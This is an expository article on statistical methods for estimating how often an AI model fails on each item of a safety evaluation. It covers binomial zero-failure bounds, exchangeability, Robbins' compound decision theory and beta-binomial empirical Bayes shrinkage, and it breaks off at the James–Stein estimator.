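# Estimating how often an AI model fails on each test item: empirical Bayes pooling and the exchangeability assumption

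## What a few trials reveal about one test item

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something it should not, such as helping with a fraud, by giving it a set of prompts or tasks, often hundreds or thousands of them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next. Yet evaluators usually run each prompt only a handful of times, which is enough to measure the failure rate over the whole set but far too few to measure it for any one prompt. Empirical Bayes is a family of statistical methods for estimating the failure rate on each prompt. The analyst first uses the results from all the prompts to estimate how failure rates vary, then uses that variation to correct the estimate for each prompt.

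An *item* is one fixed test prompt or task. A *trial* is one response the model samples for an item, and a *judge*, either a person or another model, decides whether that response counts as a failure. The *item failure rate*, $p_i$, is the probability that one trial of item $i$ is a failure while the model, its settings and the scoring stay the same. The *aggregate failure rate* is the share of failures among all trials of all items.

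### One aggregate rate, many possible collections

An aggregate failure rate of 5% could mean that every item fails 5% of the time, or that 5% of the items always fail and the rest never do. With one trial on each of 1,000 items, about 50 fail in either case. A second trial starts to separate the two cases, because all 50 fail again if they are items that always fail, but only two or three do if every item has a 5% failure rate. After five trials, about 23% of the items have failed at least once if the rate is uniform, compared with 5% if the same items always fail.

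The difference affects what a developer should do next. A developer can work through a list of fifty bad prompts. If each of the 1,000 prompts instead fails 5% of the time, a user who sends any one of them twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

Real collections lie somewhere in between. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its prompts by policy-derived risk category, five times each on the small open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B. They then ran a separate batch of 150 trials per prompt. The aggregate failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 1,840 would have failed at least once in five trials, and practically all would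 have done so in 150. Failures therefore cluster on a minority of prompts. But of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five of the first trials, 790 failed at least once in the 150-trial run.

### The binomial model, and what zero failures means

If the trials of an item are independent of one another given $p_i$, the number of failures $X_i$ in $n$ trials follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X_i = x \mid p_i) = \binom{n}{x} p_i^x (1-p_i)^{n-x}.$$

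The obvious estimate of $p_i$ is the observed rate $X_i/n$. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. For an item that fails 5% of the time and gets five trials, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points, about twice the rate itself. With five trials the observed rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so no possible result is close to 5%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 475 trials. By contrast, Broadwater and Broadwater's five-trial run contains 28,470 trials in total, so the standard error of the aggregate rate for those prompts is at most 0.16 points.

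Because $p_i$ is unknown, analysts substitute the observed failure rate into the formula. After zero failures, this gives a standard error of zero, as if $p_i$ were known exactly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticizes guidance on AI evaluation for relying on normal approximations of this kind, which suit large samples but not the small ones that many evaluators have.

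An exact treatment of zero failures is easy. An item with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ trials cleanly with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small trials of new treatments in which no patient has been harmed. The limit is 63% after three trials without a failure, 45% after five, 14% after twenty and 3% after a hundred. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$, the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. At five trials the rule gives 60% instead of 45%, which is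 too inaccurate to use. The exact limit falls below 1% after 299 trials without a failure, and running that many for every prompt in Broadwater and Broadwater's collection would take 1.7 million responses.

The 45% is the highest failure rate at which five clean trials would still happen at least one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the item's failure rate, and it does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 45%. Calculating that chance requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes which failure rates were plausible before the trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when the count is zero, partly because the standard "noninformative" priors disagree with one another. After five clean trials, for example, a uniform prior gives an expected failure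 rate of 14%, while Jeffreys' prior, another common default, gives 8%.

They also warn that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when used in further calculations. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, anyone who assigned 45% to each of the 4,923 clean prompts would predict an aggregate failure rate of at least 39%, but the measured rate is 7.5%. The per-item limit doesn't use the information that the other items provide about the clean ones.

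### When repeated trials are not independent

The binomial model assumes that trials of an item are independent given $p_i$. This is an approximation, because a temporary server fault or a change the provider made to the model that week can affect several trials at once. If any two trials of an item have correlation $\rho$ given $p_i$, the variance of the observed rate grows by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, five trials give less information than three independent ones, and the zero-failure limit above is too low.

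Temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, also matters. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. At temperature 0, where sampling should be deterministic, Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical responses to all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%. Larsen thinks hardware rounding differences probably caused the remaining variation. Five trials from one session at temperature 0 may therefore provide little more information than one. Mixing settings causes a different problem, because a prompt then has no single $p_i$. Larsen's main figure, that 18–28% of prompts changed label over 20 responses, combines all four temperatures. With temperature fixed, a single Llama response matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature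 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Judges also make errors. Larsen found that the judge gave different labels to byte-identical responses for 9 of 154 Qwen prompts. Judge noise that is independent across trials doesn't violate the binomial model, because it becomes part of $p_i$. Misreading an item the same way every time is worse, because more trials won't reveal the mistake. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge agreed with a human scorer on 80% of 200 responses, so the $p_i$ in their study is a rate of *judged* failures. Arawjo recommends correcting for such bias with a small set of human labels.

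### Many items, few trials

Safety benchmarks usually collect only one to three responses per prompt, because they have to cover many kinds of harm and every extra trial costs money. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured what this practice misses. The method is named after a practice in reliability engineering, where testers expose electronic parts to heat or vibration to reveal faults sooner. Broadwater drew 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, five from each of 18 risk categories, and gave them to four models. The first pass imitated a normal benchmark, with three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The second collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, and fewer at higher temperatures. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

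In the first pass, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had similar scores of 0.978 and 0.989, on a scale where 1 is perfectly safe. In the second pass, at temperature 0, 19.5% of Gemma's responses were failures, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. The share of prompts with no observed failure also fell for all four models.

The extra trials do not explain the whole contrast. The first pass gave half credit to a response that did not clearly refuse, and the second counted it as a failure. Gemma produced many such responses (14.1% of the total). Rescoring the second-pass labels by the first-pass rule gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, so the scoring rule explains part of the gap. The number of trials cannot explain the rest, because an average over three trials has the same expected value as an average over a hundred if prompts and settings are the same. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability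 Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports a mean failure rate of 14.4% over the four models at only three trials per prompt. Its claim that shallow testing understates risk is right about the number of prompts that can fail but wrong about the aggregate rate, as the nearly identical rates of 7.50% and 7.54% in the later and much larger study confirm.

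Three trials cannot sort the items by failure rate. In the companion paper, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. An item that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of showing no failures in three trials, which makes it indistinguishable from an item that never fails.

Running more trials per item can be cheap when the prompts are short. Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts on one model costs 6 cents with three trials each and 95 cents with fifty. Running hundreds of trials on each of several thousand items costs far more, especially when each trial is a long task with tools. The alternative is to keep the existing trials and use the results on other items to help estimate each item's failure rate.

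### Exchangeable items

Using other items in this way requires an assumption about how the items are related. The usual one is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the items' failure rates stays the same under any reordering of the items. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes it as a judgement that the labels identifying the individual quantities are uninformative. For example, an evaluator who knows the items only by number, in shuffled order, has no reason to expect more failures from item 17 than from item 1,203.

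Exchangeable items can have different failure rates. In the collection where 5% of items always fail, the rates differ as much as possible, yet the items are exchangeable for anyone who cannot tell beforehand which ones will fail. The assumption depends on what the evaluator knows before testing, so a colleague who knows more may have to reject it for the same items. In Bernardo's example of a drug trial with several doses and patients of both sexes and various ethnic groups, the responses are not exchangeable overall, though they often are within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. Similarly, category or difficulty labels can make test items exchangeable only within groups that share a label.

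In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what the assumption commits one to. Exchangeable quantities behave exactly as if someone had first picked a distribution $G$ at random and then drawn every quantity independently from $G$. For item failure rates, with $A_1, \dots, A_N$ standing for any ranges of values,

$$P(p_1 \in A_1, \dots, p_N \in A_N) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{N} G(A_i)\, d\mu(G),$$

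where $\mu$ describes the uncertainty about $G$. This $G$ is the prior that the zero-failure problem called for. Bernardo stresses that the theorem only guarantees that a prior exists, and never specifies it. In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates $G$ from the data. (The same theorem also works one level down: if the trials of one item are exchangeable, there is a $p_i$ given which they are independent.)

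This form of the theorem requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Suppose exactly one of two items fails, and each is equally likely to be the one that fails. The items are exchangeable, but no $G$ reproduces them, because a failure on one rules out a failure on the other. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, point out that items from an open-ended supply of similar prompts can never be negatively correlated. They call it implausible to treat the questions of a composite benchmark as independent trials, because a model that is good at mathematics is likely to be good at physics too. This positive correlation makes it possible to borrow information across items, since a failure on one item is evidence about $G$, and through $G$ about every other item.

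### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

An analyst can estimate the items' failure rates in three ways. *No pooling* estimates each item's rate from its own trials alone, *complete pooling* gives every item the aggregate rate, and *partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two. A case study for the statistical programming language Stan relates all three to the variance of the true rates across items, with complete pooling corresponding to zero variance, no pooling to infinite variance, and partial pooling to values in between.

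Take 1,000 exchangeable items with five trials each, an aggregate failure rate of 5%, and true item rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Bernardo gives a formula for the weight on a group's own average, and its counterpart for failure rates is

$$w = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2 + v},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the item failure rates and $v$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the noise in a single trial. Here $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $v = 0.0375$, so $w = 0.57$.

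| Failures in 5 trials | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 59% |

The two 5% collections described earlier are limiting cases. If every item fails 5% of the time, $\sigma^2$ and $w$ are both zero, and complete pooling is correct. If 5% of items always fail and the rest never do, a single trial has no noise, so $w$ is one and each item's own record is enough to estimate its failure rate.

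The Stan case study uses the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season, and their hits over the rest of the season, which roughly show how good each player really was. The group batted .265 at the start. Each of the four best starters did worse over the rest of the season (Roberto Clemente went from .400 to .346), and each of the three worst did better. Estimating each player from his own early at-bats alone (no pooling) had exaggerated the differences between players, but giving every player the group average (complete pooling) would have erased them, even though Clemente really was well above average.

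According to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, the older literature treated pooling as a big step that needed a strong substantive reason, and as late as 1972 Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior was "practically realistic". In the simplest models today, the spread of the true values relative to the error in measuring them determines how much to pool. The table uses a known spread, but in an actual evaluation the analyst has to estimate it from the same few trials per item. With only one trial per item, the data contain no information about it.

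## Robbins' compound decision problem

Pooling makes intuitive sense for baseball players, who all play the same game. In 1950 the American statistician Herbert Robbins showed that, less intuitively, it can also help with quantities that have nothing to do with one another. He took many separate problems of the same form and scored a method by its total or average loss over all of them, a setup he called a *compound decision problem*. He published the work in 1951 as *Asymptotically Subminimax Solutions of Compound Statistical Decision Problems*. To stress how unrelated the problems could be, Robbins wrote that one observation might concern a butterfly in Ecuador, another an oyster in Maryland and a third the temperature of a star. According to Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, this illustration led many of his contemporaries to regard the theory as elegant but useless.

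### The 1951 example

There are $N$ problems with one observation each. The observations are independent, and $X_i$ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean $\theta_i$ that is either $-1$ or $+1$. The statistician must decide which mean each observation has and aims to make as few errors as possible in total.

The obvious method is to answer $+1$ when $X_i$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. It errs whenever the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. This is the standard test for a single problem in which both kinds of error matter equally.

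Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 means are $+1$ and the other 900 are $-1$. The sign rule assigns every observation near 0.5 to $+1$, because a value of 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely under a mean of $+1$ as under a mean of $-1$. But there are nine times as many means of $-1$, so the sign rule is wrong about roughly 77% of these observations.

The best cutoff is the point at which the two groups contribute equally many observations. At a value $x$, the likelihood ratio in favor of $+1$ is $e^{2x}$. If $s$ is the share of means equal to $+1$, the cutoff $c$ solves $s\,e^{2c} = 1-s$, so

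$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

For $s = 0.1$ this is half of $\ln 9$, or about 1.10, and the error rate falls from 15.9% to 7.0%.

| Errors among 1,000 problems | Cutoff 0 (sign) | Cutoff 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Means of +1 called −1 (out of 100) | 16 | 54 |
| Means of −1 called +1 (out of 900) | 143 | 16 |
| Total | 159 | 70 |

The statistician doesn't know $s$ but can estimate it from the observations. Their average $\bar{X}$ has expected value $2s-1$, so the estimate is $(1+\bar{X})/2$. Robbins' rule puts this estimate into the formula for $c$. (If $\bar{X}$ falls below $-1$ or above $+1$, the rule gives every problem the same answer.) The standard error of the estimated share is $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 problems and 5 points for 100. Even a 5-point mistake has little effect here, since a statistician who thinks the share is 5% or 15% still errs on less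 than 7.5% of the problems. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, considers 100 problems enough to come reasonably close to the ideal error rates.

The gain depends on the composition of the collection. It is 4 or 5 points at a share of 20% and zero at 50%, where the best cutoff is zero. Near 50%, Robbins' rule is slightly worse than the sign rule because it introduces error by estimating a cutoff that was already right, but this disadvantage vanishes as $N$ grows. The sign rule is *minimax*, meaning that no other rule has a lower worst-case error rate. Robbins' rule has nearly the same worst case and does much better on many collections, which is why the title of his paper uses the phrase "asymptotically subminimax".

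### Why independent problems help

The measurement of the oyster contains information about $s$, though not about the butterfly, and $s$ determines how many errors a given cutoff will produce over the whole collection. The problems are connected because we count their errors together. Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, describes the result as a refutation of the naive intuition that independent experiments contain no useful information for one another.

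Neyman admitted that Robbins' rule may strike some minds as "revolting". He was thinking of a buyer who inspects a few pairs of shoes from each of many lots, then accepts or rejects each lot. Under the rule, whether the buyer accepts one manufacturer's lot depends partly on the defects in its competitors' shoes.

An evaluator who wants to flag failure-prone test items faces the same problem, with items in place of lots and failed trials in place of defective pairs. Suppose sound items fail 5% of the time, failure-prone items fail 40% of the time, and each of 1,000 items gets five trials. Exactly one failure in five trials is 1.27 times as likely at a 40% failure rate as at 5%, so an evaluator who considers each item in isolation will flag every item that fails at least once. If 100 items are failure-prone, this catches 92 of them but also flags about 204 sound ones. Requiring at least two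 failures catches only 66 failure-prone items but flags only 20 sound ones, reducing the total number of errors from about 210 to 54.

The evaluator can use the aggregate failure rate to choose the cutoff. The expected value of this rate is $0.05 + 0.35s$, where $s$ is the share of failure-prone items, so an aggregate rate of 8.5% gives an estimated share of 10%.

In both examples, the improvement comes with more errors on the rare group. The share of $+1$ means that the statistician misses rises from 16% to 54%, and the number of failure-prone items that the evaluator misses rises from 8 to 34. That could be a bad result for a safety evaluation, but it comes from counting both kinds of error equally, which the theory doesn't require. If the evaluator treats a missed item as worse than about seven false alarms, flagging after a single failure is again the better policy. The evaluator still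 needs $s$ to work out which policy is better.

### Compound loss and two classes of rules

No real collection has just two failure rates, both known in advance. (Neyman had the same reservation about shoes.) In the general problem, each of the $N$ items has its own fixed rate $p_i$, and an estimator turns the failure counts of all the items, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_N)$, into estimates $\hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_N$. With squared error as the loss, the *compound risk* is

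$$R(\hat{p}, p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{p}_i(X) - p_i\right)^2\right].$$

The expectation is taken only over the random trials, because the rates are fixed. For flagging, each term would instead be the probability of a wrong decision, possibly with misses weighted more heavily.

A *separable* rule applies one fixed function to each item's own count, $\hat{p}_i = t(X_i)$. Partial pooling with a known mean and spread is separable because every item with one failure in five trials gets the same estimate (14% in the earlier example), regardless of the other items' counts.

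A *permutation-equivariant* rule ignores the order of the items, so each item keeps its estimate when the items are shuffled. All separable rules have this property. Robbins' rule is not separable, because its cutoff depends on the average of all the observations, but it is also permutation-equivariant. A rule that treats the first hundred items differently from the rest is not permutation-equivariant.

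An evaluator who doesn't know which items are riskier can ignore their order without increasing the worst-case error. Any estimator can be applied to every possible ordering of the data, and the results averaged after the items are put back in place. As Liang and Han (2025) note in *Sharp mean-field analysis of permutation mixtures and permutation-invariant decisions*, the averaged estimator ignores order, and its mean squared error is no larger than the worst error of the original over all orderings of the rates. In the compound problem, ignoring order takes the place of assuming exchangeability. The evaluator makes no claim about the rates, which are fixed and so have no joint distribution that could be exchangeable.

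Robbins' central observation concerns separable rules. Let $G_N$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/N$ on each of the actual rates in the collection. Then for any function $t$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[(t(X_i)-p_i)^2\right] = \int \mathbb{E}\left[(t(X)-p)^2 \mid p\right] dG_N(p).$$

The left side is the compound risk. The right side is the risk in a different problem, that of estimating a single rate $p$ drawn at random from the collection. They are equal because the average of a list is the expected value of an entry picked at random. Weinstein (2021), in *On the Minimum Attainable Risk in Permutation Invariant Problems*, points out that the calculation doesn't need the items' results to be independent, since each term involves only one item's count.

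Bayes' rule solves the problem on the right, so it also gives the best separable rule for the problem on the left:

$$t^*(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} p_i\, f(x \mid p_i)}{\sum_{i} f(x \mid p_i)},$$

where $f(x \mid p)$ is the binomial probability of $x$ failures at rate $p$. This is a weighted average of the rates in the collection, with more weight on the rates that better explain the count. A prior has appeared in a problem that contains no random rates. It describes the composition of the collection, and nobody has to believe that nature drew the items from it.

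### The oracle who knows the rates but not their owners

The formula for $t^*$ requires the list of true rates, which the evaluator doesn't have. Statisticians therefore treat it as the method of an imaginary *oracle* and ask how close a real method can come. *Approximate independence of permutation mixtures* (2024) credits the statisticians Brown and Greenshtein with a version in which the oracle knows the unordered set of rates but not which item has which. For the collection of 1,000 items above, this oracle would know that 100 of them fail 40% of the time, but would have to work out which ones from the trials.

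An oracle with this knowledge has no reason to use only separable rules. Greenshtein and Ritov (2019), in *Comment*, consider the smallest case, with two observations of variance 1 and an oracle who knows that one mean is $-1$ and the other $+1$. Suppose the observations are 0 and 4. The best separable rule estimates the means as about 0 and 1, because an observation of 0 on its own is equally compatible with either mean. But the 4 almost certainly came from the mean of $+1$, which leaves $-1$ for the other, so an oracle who uses both observations estimates $-1$ and $+1$. On average, this oracle's squared error is 48% lower than the best separable rule's. Doubling the data would give the same advantage, because the two means are opposites and the second observation with its sign reversed is therefore another measurement of the first mean.

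This matters because the usual argument for empirical Bayes is that a practical method does nearly as well as the separable oracle, so no method could do much better. Greenshtein and Ritov require the oracle in such an argument to know everything the statistician knows, to be no more restricted than the statistician, and to make the best use of that knowledge and freedom. The separable oracle fails the second condition because it can't use data from other items to estimate an item, as empirical Bayes does. The the right benchmark is the order-ignoring oracle, which can use any permutation-equivariant rule, so the argument works only if the two oracles have nearly the same risk.

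### Why the gap closes

The separable and order-ignoring oracles give different estimates for two items, but usually nearly agree for many. If the rates are shuffled among the items at random, the separable oracle's estimate is the expected rate of an item given its own count, and the order-ignoring oracle's estimate is the expected rate given all the counts. The other items' counts help only because each rate is assigned exactly once. Weinstein compares the difference between the oracles to the difference between sampling without replacement and sampling with replacement, which becomes negligible when the pool is large.

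In the two-item case, learning that the other mean is $+1$ determines this item's mean. With 1,000 items, 100 of them failure-prone, learning that one other item is failure-prone lowers the chance for this item only from 10% to 9.9%. To learn more, the oracle would have to determine whether the other 999 items include 99 or 100 failure-prone ones. But one extra failure-prone item adds fewer than two failures to the expected total, while the total varies by about 18 from one run of the evaluation to the next.

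Hannan and Robbins (1955), in *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions*, gave the first proof of this kind. They generalized the 1951 example from two normal distributions to any two known distributions, with a weighted probability of error as the loss. For large $N$, they found decision rules whose risk is uniformly close to that of the best rule that ignores order, meaning that the closeness doesn't depend on how many of the problems belong to each distribution, or which ones. Later work added rates of convergence. Gilliland, Hannan and Huang, in *Asymptotic Solutions to the Two State Component Compound Decision Problem* (1976), put a uniform prior on the unknown share and obtained a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ for every sequence of states, which strongly supported a conjecture from Robbins' original paper.

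Greenshtein and Ritov (2008), in *Asymptotic efficiency of simple decisions for the compound decision problem*, sharpened the comparison between the two oracles for estimation with squared error. Hannan and Robbins had shown in a special case that the difference in *total* risk grows more slowly than $N$. Under Greenshtein and Ritov's conditions it stays bounded, so the difference in average risk shrinks like $1/N$. The stronger result is important when nearly all the parameters are zero, as on a benchmark where a model almost never fails. The average risk then goes to zero for any sensible method, so we learn little from knowing that the difference between two average risks does too.

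Their conditions require, roughly, that the parameters stay within fixed bounds and lie close enough together that many of them could plausibly have produced any given observation. Without such conditions, the gap can persist. In *No need for an oracle*, Ritov (2023) constructs a collection in which the means form more clusters, spaced further apart, as items are added, with about the same number of items in each cluster. The order-ignoring oracle can tell which cluster an observation belongs to, which leaves a small matching problem within the cluster, like the one with two items. Adding clusters doesn't make that problem larger, so this oracle keeps its advantage however many items there are.

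This example is not much of a concern for failure rates estimated from a few trials, because the rates lie between 0 and 1 and can't keep moving apart relative to the noise. Liang and Han support this with results on the statistical distance between data from shuffled parameters and data from independent draws. For observations with a limited number of possible values, such as the six possible counts in five trials, this distance stays bounded however large $N$ gets, provided that one of the values has at least some minimum probability for every item. Liang and Han also bound the difference in total risk for normal observations with means between $-h$ and $h$ by a multiple of the smaller of $h^4$ and $h(\ln N)^{3/2}$. The bound from the 2008 argument grows exponentially in $h^2$, so it is useless for widely spread means.

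The gap can close slowly as $N$ grows. In Greenshtein and Ritov's 2019 simulation, with means drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the order-ignoring oracle still performed clearly better at $N = 150$. They could only approximate this oracle's method, since the exact calculation sums over all $N!$ orderings, so the true gap was at least as large as the measured one. Ritov now doubts that the comparison is worthwhile, because one oracle is too restricted to define a bound and the other defines a bound that is unattainable in a small collection. He replaces both with a game in which an opponent chooses the parameters from a restricted set, and argues that a standard empirical Bayes method is minimax in that game.

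For an evaluation with thousands of items, I think the dispute matters more for the logic of the proof than for the numbers.

### Fixed rates or random draws

The compound problem treats the rates as fixed numbers. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins instead assumed that the same estimation problem recurs, with the parameter drawn independently each time from the same unknown distribution $G$. An analyst who knew $G$ would apply Bayes' rule. Robbins showed that the accumulated observations can substitute for knowing $G$, and for some kinds of data, including counts, he gave formulas that don't require estimating $G$.

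Neyman illustrated this picture with a doctor who works at two clinics. The doctor knows from experience that a certain disease is much more common at one clinic than at the other, and so interprets the same test result differently at each. Neyman was willing to treat a clinic's patients as random draws from a population, but not shoe lots from San Francisco and New York. He considered it a subjective judgment which cases could be treated this way.

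The compound and empirical Bayes views lead to nearly the same calculations. Averaging the compound risk over random draws of the rates gives the empirical Bayes risk, so a method that does well on every fixed collection also does well under any $G$. Zhang calls Robbins' solutions to the two problems essentially the same, since both estimate the distribution of the parameters and then apply Bayes' rule to each one. However, $G_N$ describes the items in this collection, while $G$ describes a source that could supply more items.

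Benchmark items are more like the shoe lots. People write or select them, and the AIR-Bench prompts are not a random sample from any obvious population. The compound view applies to such a list without any assumption about where the items came from. Greenshtein and Ritov explicitly allow even a list made by an adversary who understands the estimator. But an evaluator who wants to predict failures on new prompts needs something like the 1956 assumption, that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones.

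### An average over the collection

For a large, well-behaved collection, a good empirical Bayes rule has an average loss close to the separable oracle's. Where the two oracles agree, this loss is also close to the lowest that any rule that ignores the order of the items could achieve.

Failure counts from $n$ trials per item don't fully determine the Bayes estimate, so Robbins' method for binomial data only matches an oracle who sees $n-1$ of each item's $n$ trials. With one trial per item, that oracle sees no trials and can do no better than complete pooling.

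The guarantee also does not cover rules that use information beyond the counts. If a label predicts which items the model fails, a rule that uses the label may do better. Greenshtein and Ritov think that problems without such information are rare.

A low average loss also doesn't rule out a large error on a particular item. The squared error of an estimated failure rate can't exceed 1, so among 1,000 items, an estimate of 0% for an item that always fails adds only 0.001 to the average. In Robbins' example, if the butterfly's mean is $+1$, the rule that cuts total errors by more than half raises the chance of getting that mean's sign wrong from 16% to 54%.

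The average loss is the expected loss for an item the evaluator picks at random, but not for one picked because it failed most often. Weinstein points out that estimating only the parameters behind the largest observations is not a compound decision problem under any loss function, because the data determine which parameters to estimate. He proves that the risks of the two oracles still converge for one such problem, but leaves open whether an empirical Bayes rule can match them.

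## Shrinking each item's rate with a beta prior

Robbins' best rule requires the distribution of failure rates across the collection, which can be estimated only roughly from a few trials per item. A common shortcut is to assume that the distribution belongs to a family with a simple formula, which leaves only a few parameters to estimate from the data. For failure rates the usual choice is the beta family, which has two parameters. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, calls such methods "parametric empirical Bayes". He credits the Italian statistician Corrado Gini with an empirical Bayes solution for binomial rates in 1911, forty years before Robbins' compound decision paper.

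The beta distribution has the density

$$g(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and the beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability equal to one. Its mean is $m = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and its variance is $m(1-m)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ every failure rate is equally likely. Large values of both parameters give a narrow peak around the mean, and values below one give a U shape, with most items close to 0% or 100%.

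### From counts to estimates

The method has four steps:

1. Record the number of trials $n_i$ and the number of failures $x_i$ for each item.
2. Write down the probability of each item's count as a function of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
3. Find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the counts of all the items.
4. Use those values as the prior for each item and apply Bayes' rule.

The second step averages the binomial probability over all the failure rates the item might have. The result is the beta-binomial distribution:

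$$P(X_i = x_i) = \binom{n_i}{x_i}\frac{B(\alpha + x_i,\; \beta + n_i - x_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The formula no longer contains the unknown $p_i$, so it relates the observed counts directly to the two parameters of the prior. Multiplying it over all items gives the marginal likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make this product as large as possible. They have no closed-form solution, but a numerical optimizer finds them quickly.

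When every item has the same number of trials $n$, an evaluator can also match moments. Let $m$ be the average of the observed rates, $V$ their variance, and $u = m(1-m)$. Then

$$\alpha + \beta = \frac{u - V}{V - u/n}, \qquad \alpha = m(\alpha+\beta).$$

The denominator is the variance left after subtracting what binomial noise alone would produce if all items had the same rate. If it is zero or negative, the observed rates vary no more than that noise would explain, and the method falls back on complete pooling. With one trial per item, $V$ always equals $u$, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined.

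In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why the fit should use counts and not observed rates. An earlier method fitted a beta distribution to the rates. Many items have an observed rate of exactly zero, which a beta density can't handle, so the method sorted the rates into bins. In a simulation with uniformly distributed true rates, the binned fit put too much weight on low rates, while the beta-binomial fit came much closer to the true distribution. The beta-binomial likelihood also allows a different number of trials for each item, even when the evaluator uses earlier results to decide which item to run next.

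The fourth step is easy because the beta family is *conjugate* to the binomial, meaning that Bayes' rule turns a beta prior into another beta distribution. After $x_i$ failures in $n_i$ trials, the distribution for item $i$ is $\text{Beta}(\alpha + x_i,\ \beta + n_i - x_i)$, and its mean is the estimate:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\alpha + x_i}{\alpha + \beta + n_i}.$$

### Borrowed trials

The estimate is a weighted average of the item's observed rate and the mean of the prior:

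$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{n_i}{n_i + \alpha + \beta}\cdot\frac{x_i}{n_i} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n_i+\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The shrunken estimate equals the failure rate an evaluator would get by adding $\alpha + \beta$ imaginary trials to the item's record, $\alpha$ of them failures. The other items determine how many trials to add and what share of them fail. An item's estimate moves a long way toward the prior mean if the item has few trials of its own, but hardly moves if it has hundreds.

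For example, the earlier collection has a mean failure rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 points. With five trials per item, its observed rates have a variance of 0.0175, and the moment formula gives $\alpha+\beta = 3.75$. The weight on an item's own record is then $5/8.75 = 0.57$, the same as before.

If the prior has the right mean and variance, pooling reduces the average squared error of the observed rates by a fraction $(\alpha+\beta)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$. This is the same as the weight on the prior mean, which is 43% in this example.

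### James–Stein shrinkage and the baseball players

A better-known version of the same idea came from work on normally distributed measurements. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that the obvious way to estimate three or more normal means, taking each measurement at face value, is never the best in total squared error. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a specific estimator that beats it for every possible set of true means. In the version that shrinks toward the average, with $N \geq 4$ measurements $z_i$ of variance 1, it is

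$$\hat{\mu}_i = \bar{z} + \left(1 - \frac{N-3}{S}\right)(z_i - \bar{z}), \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})^2.$$

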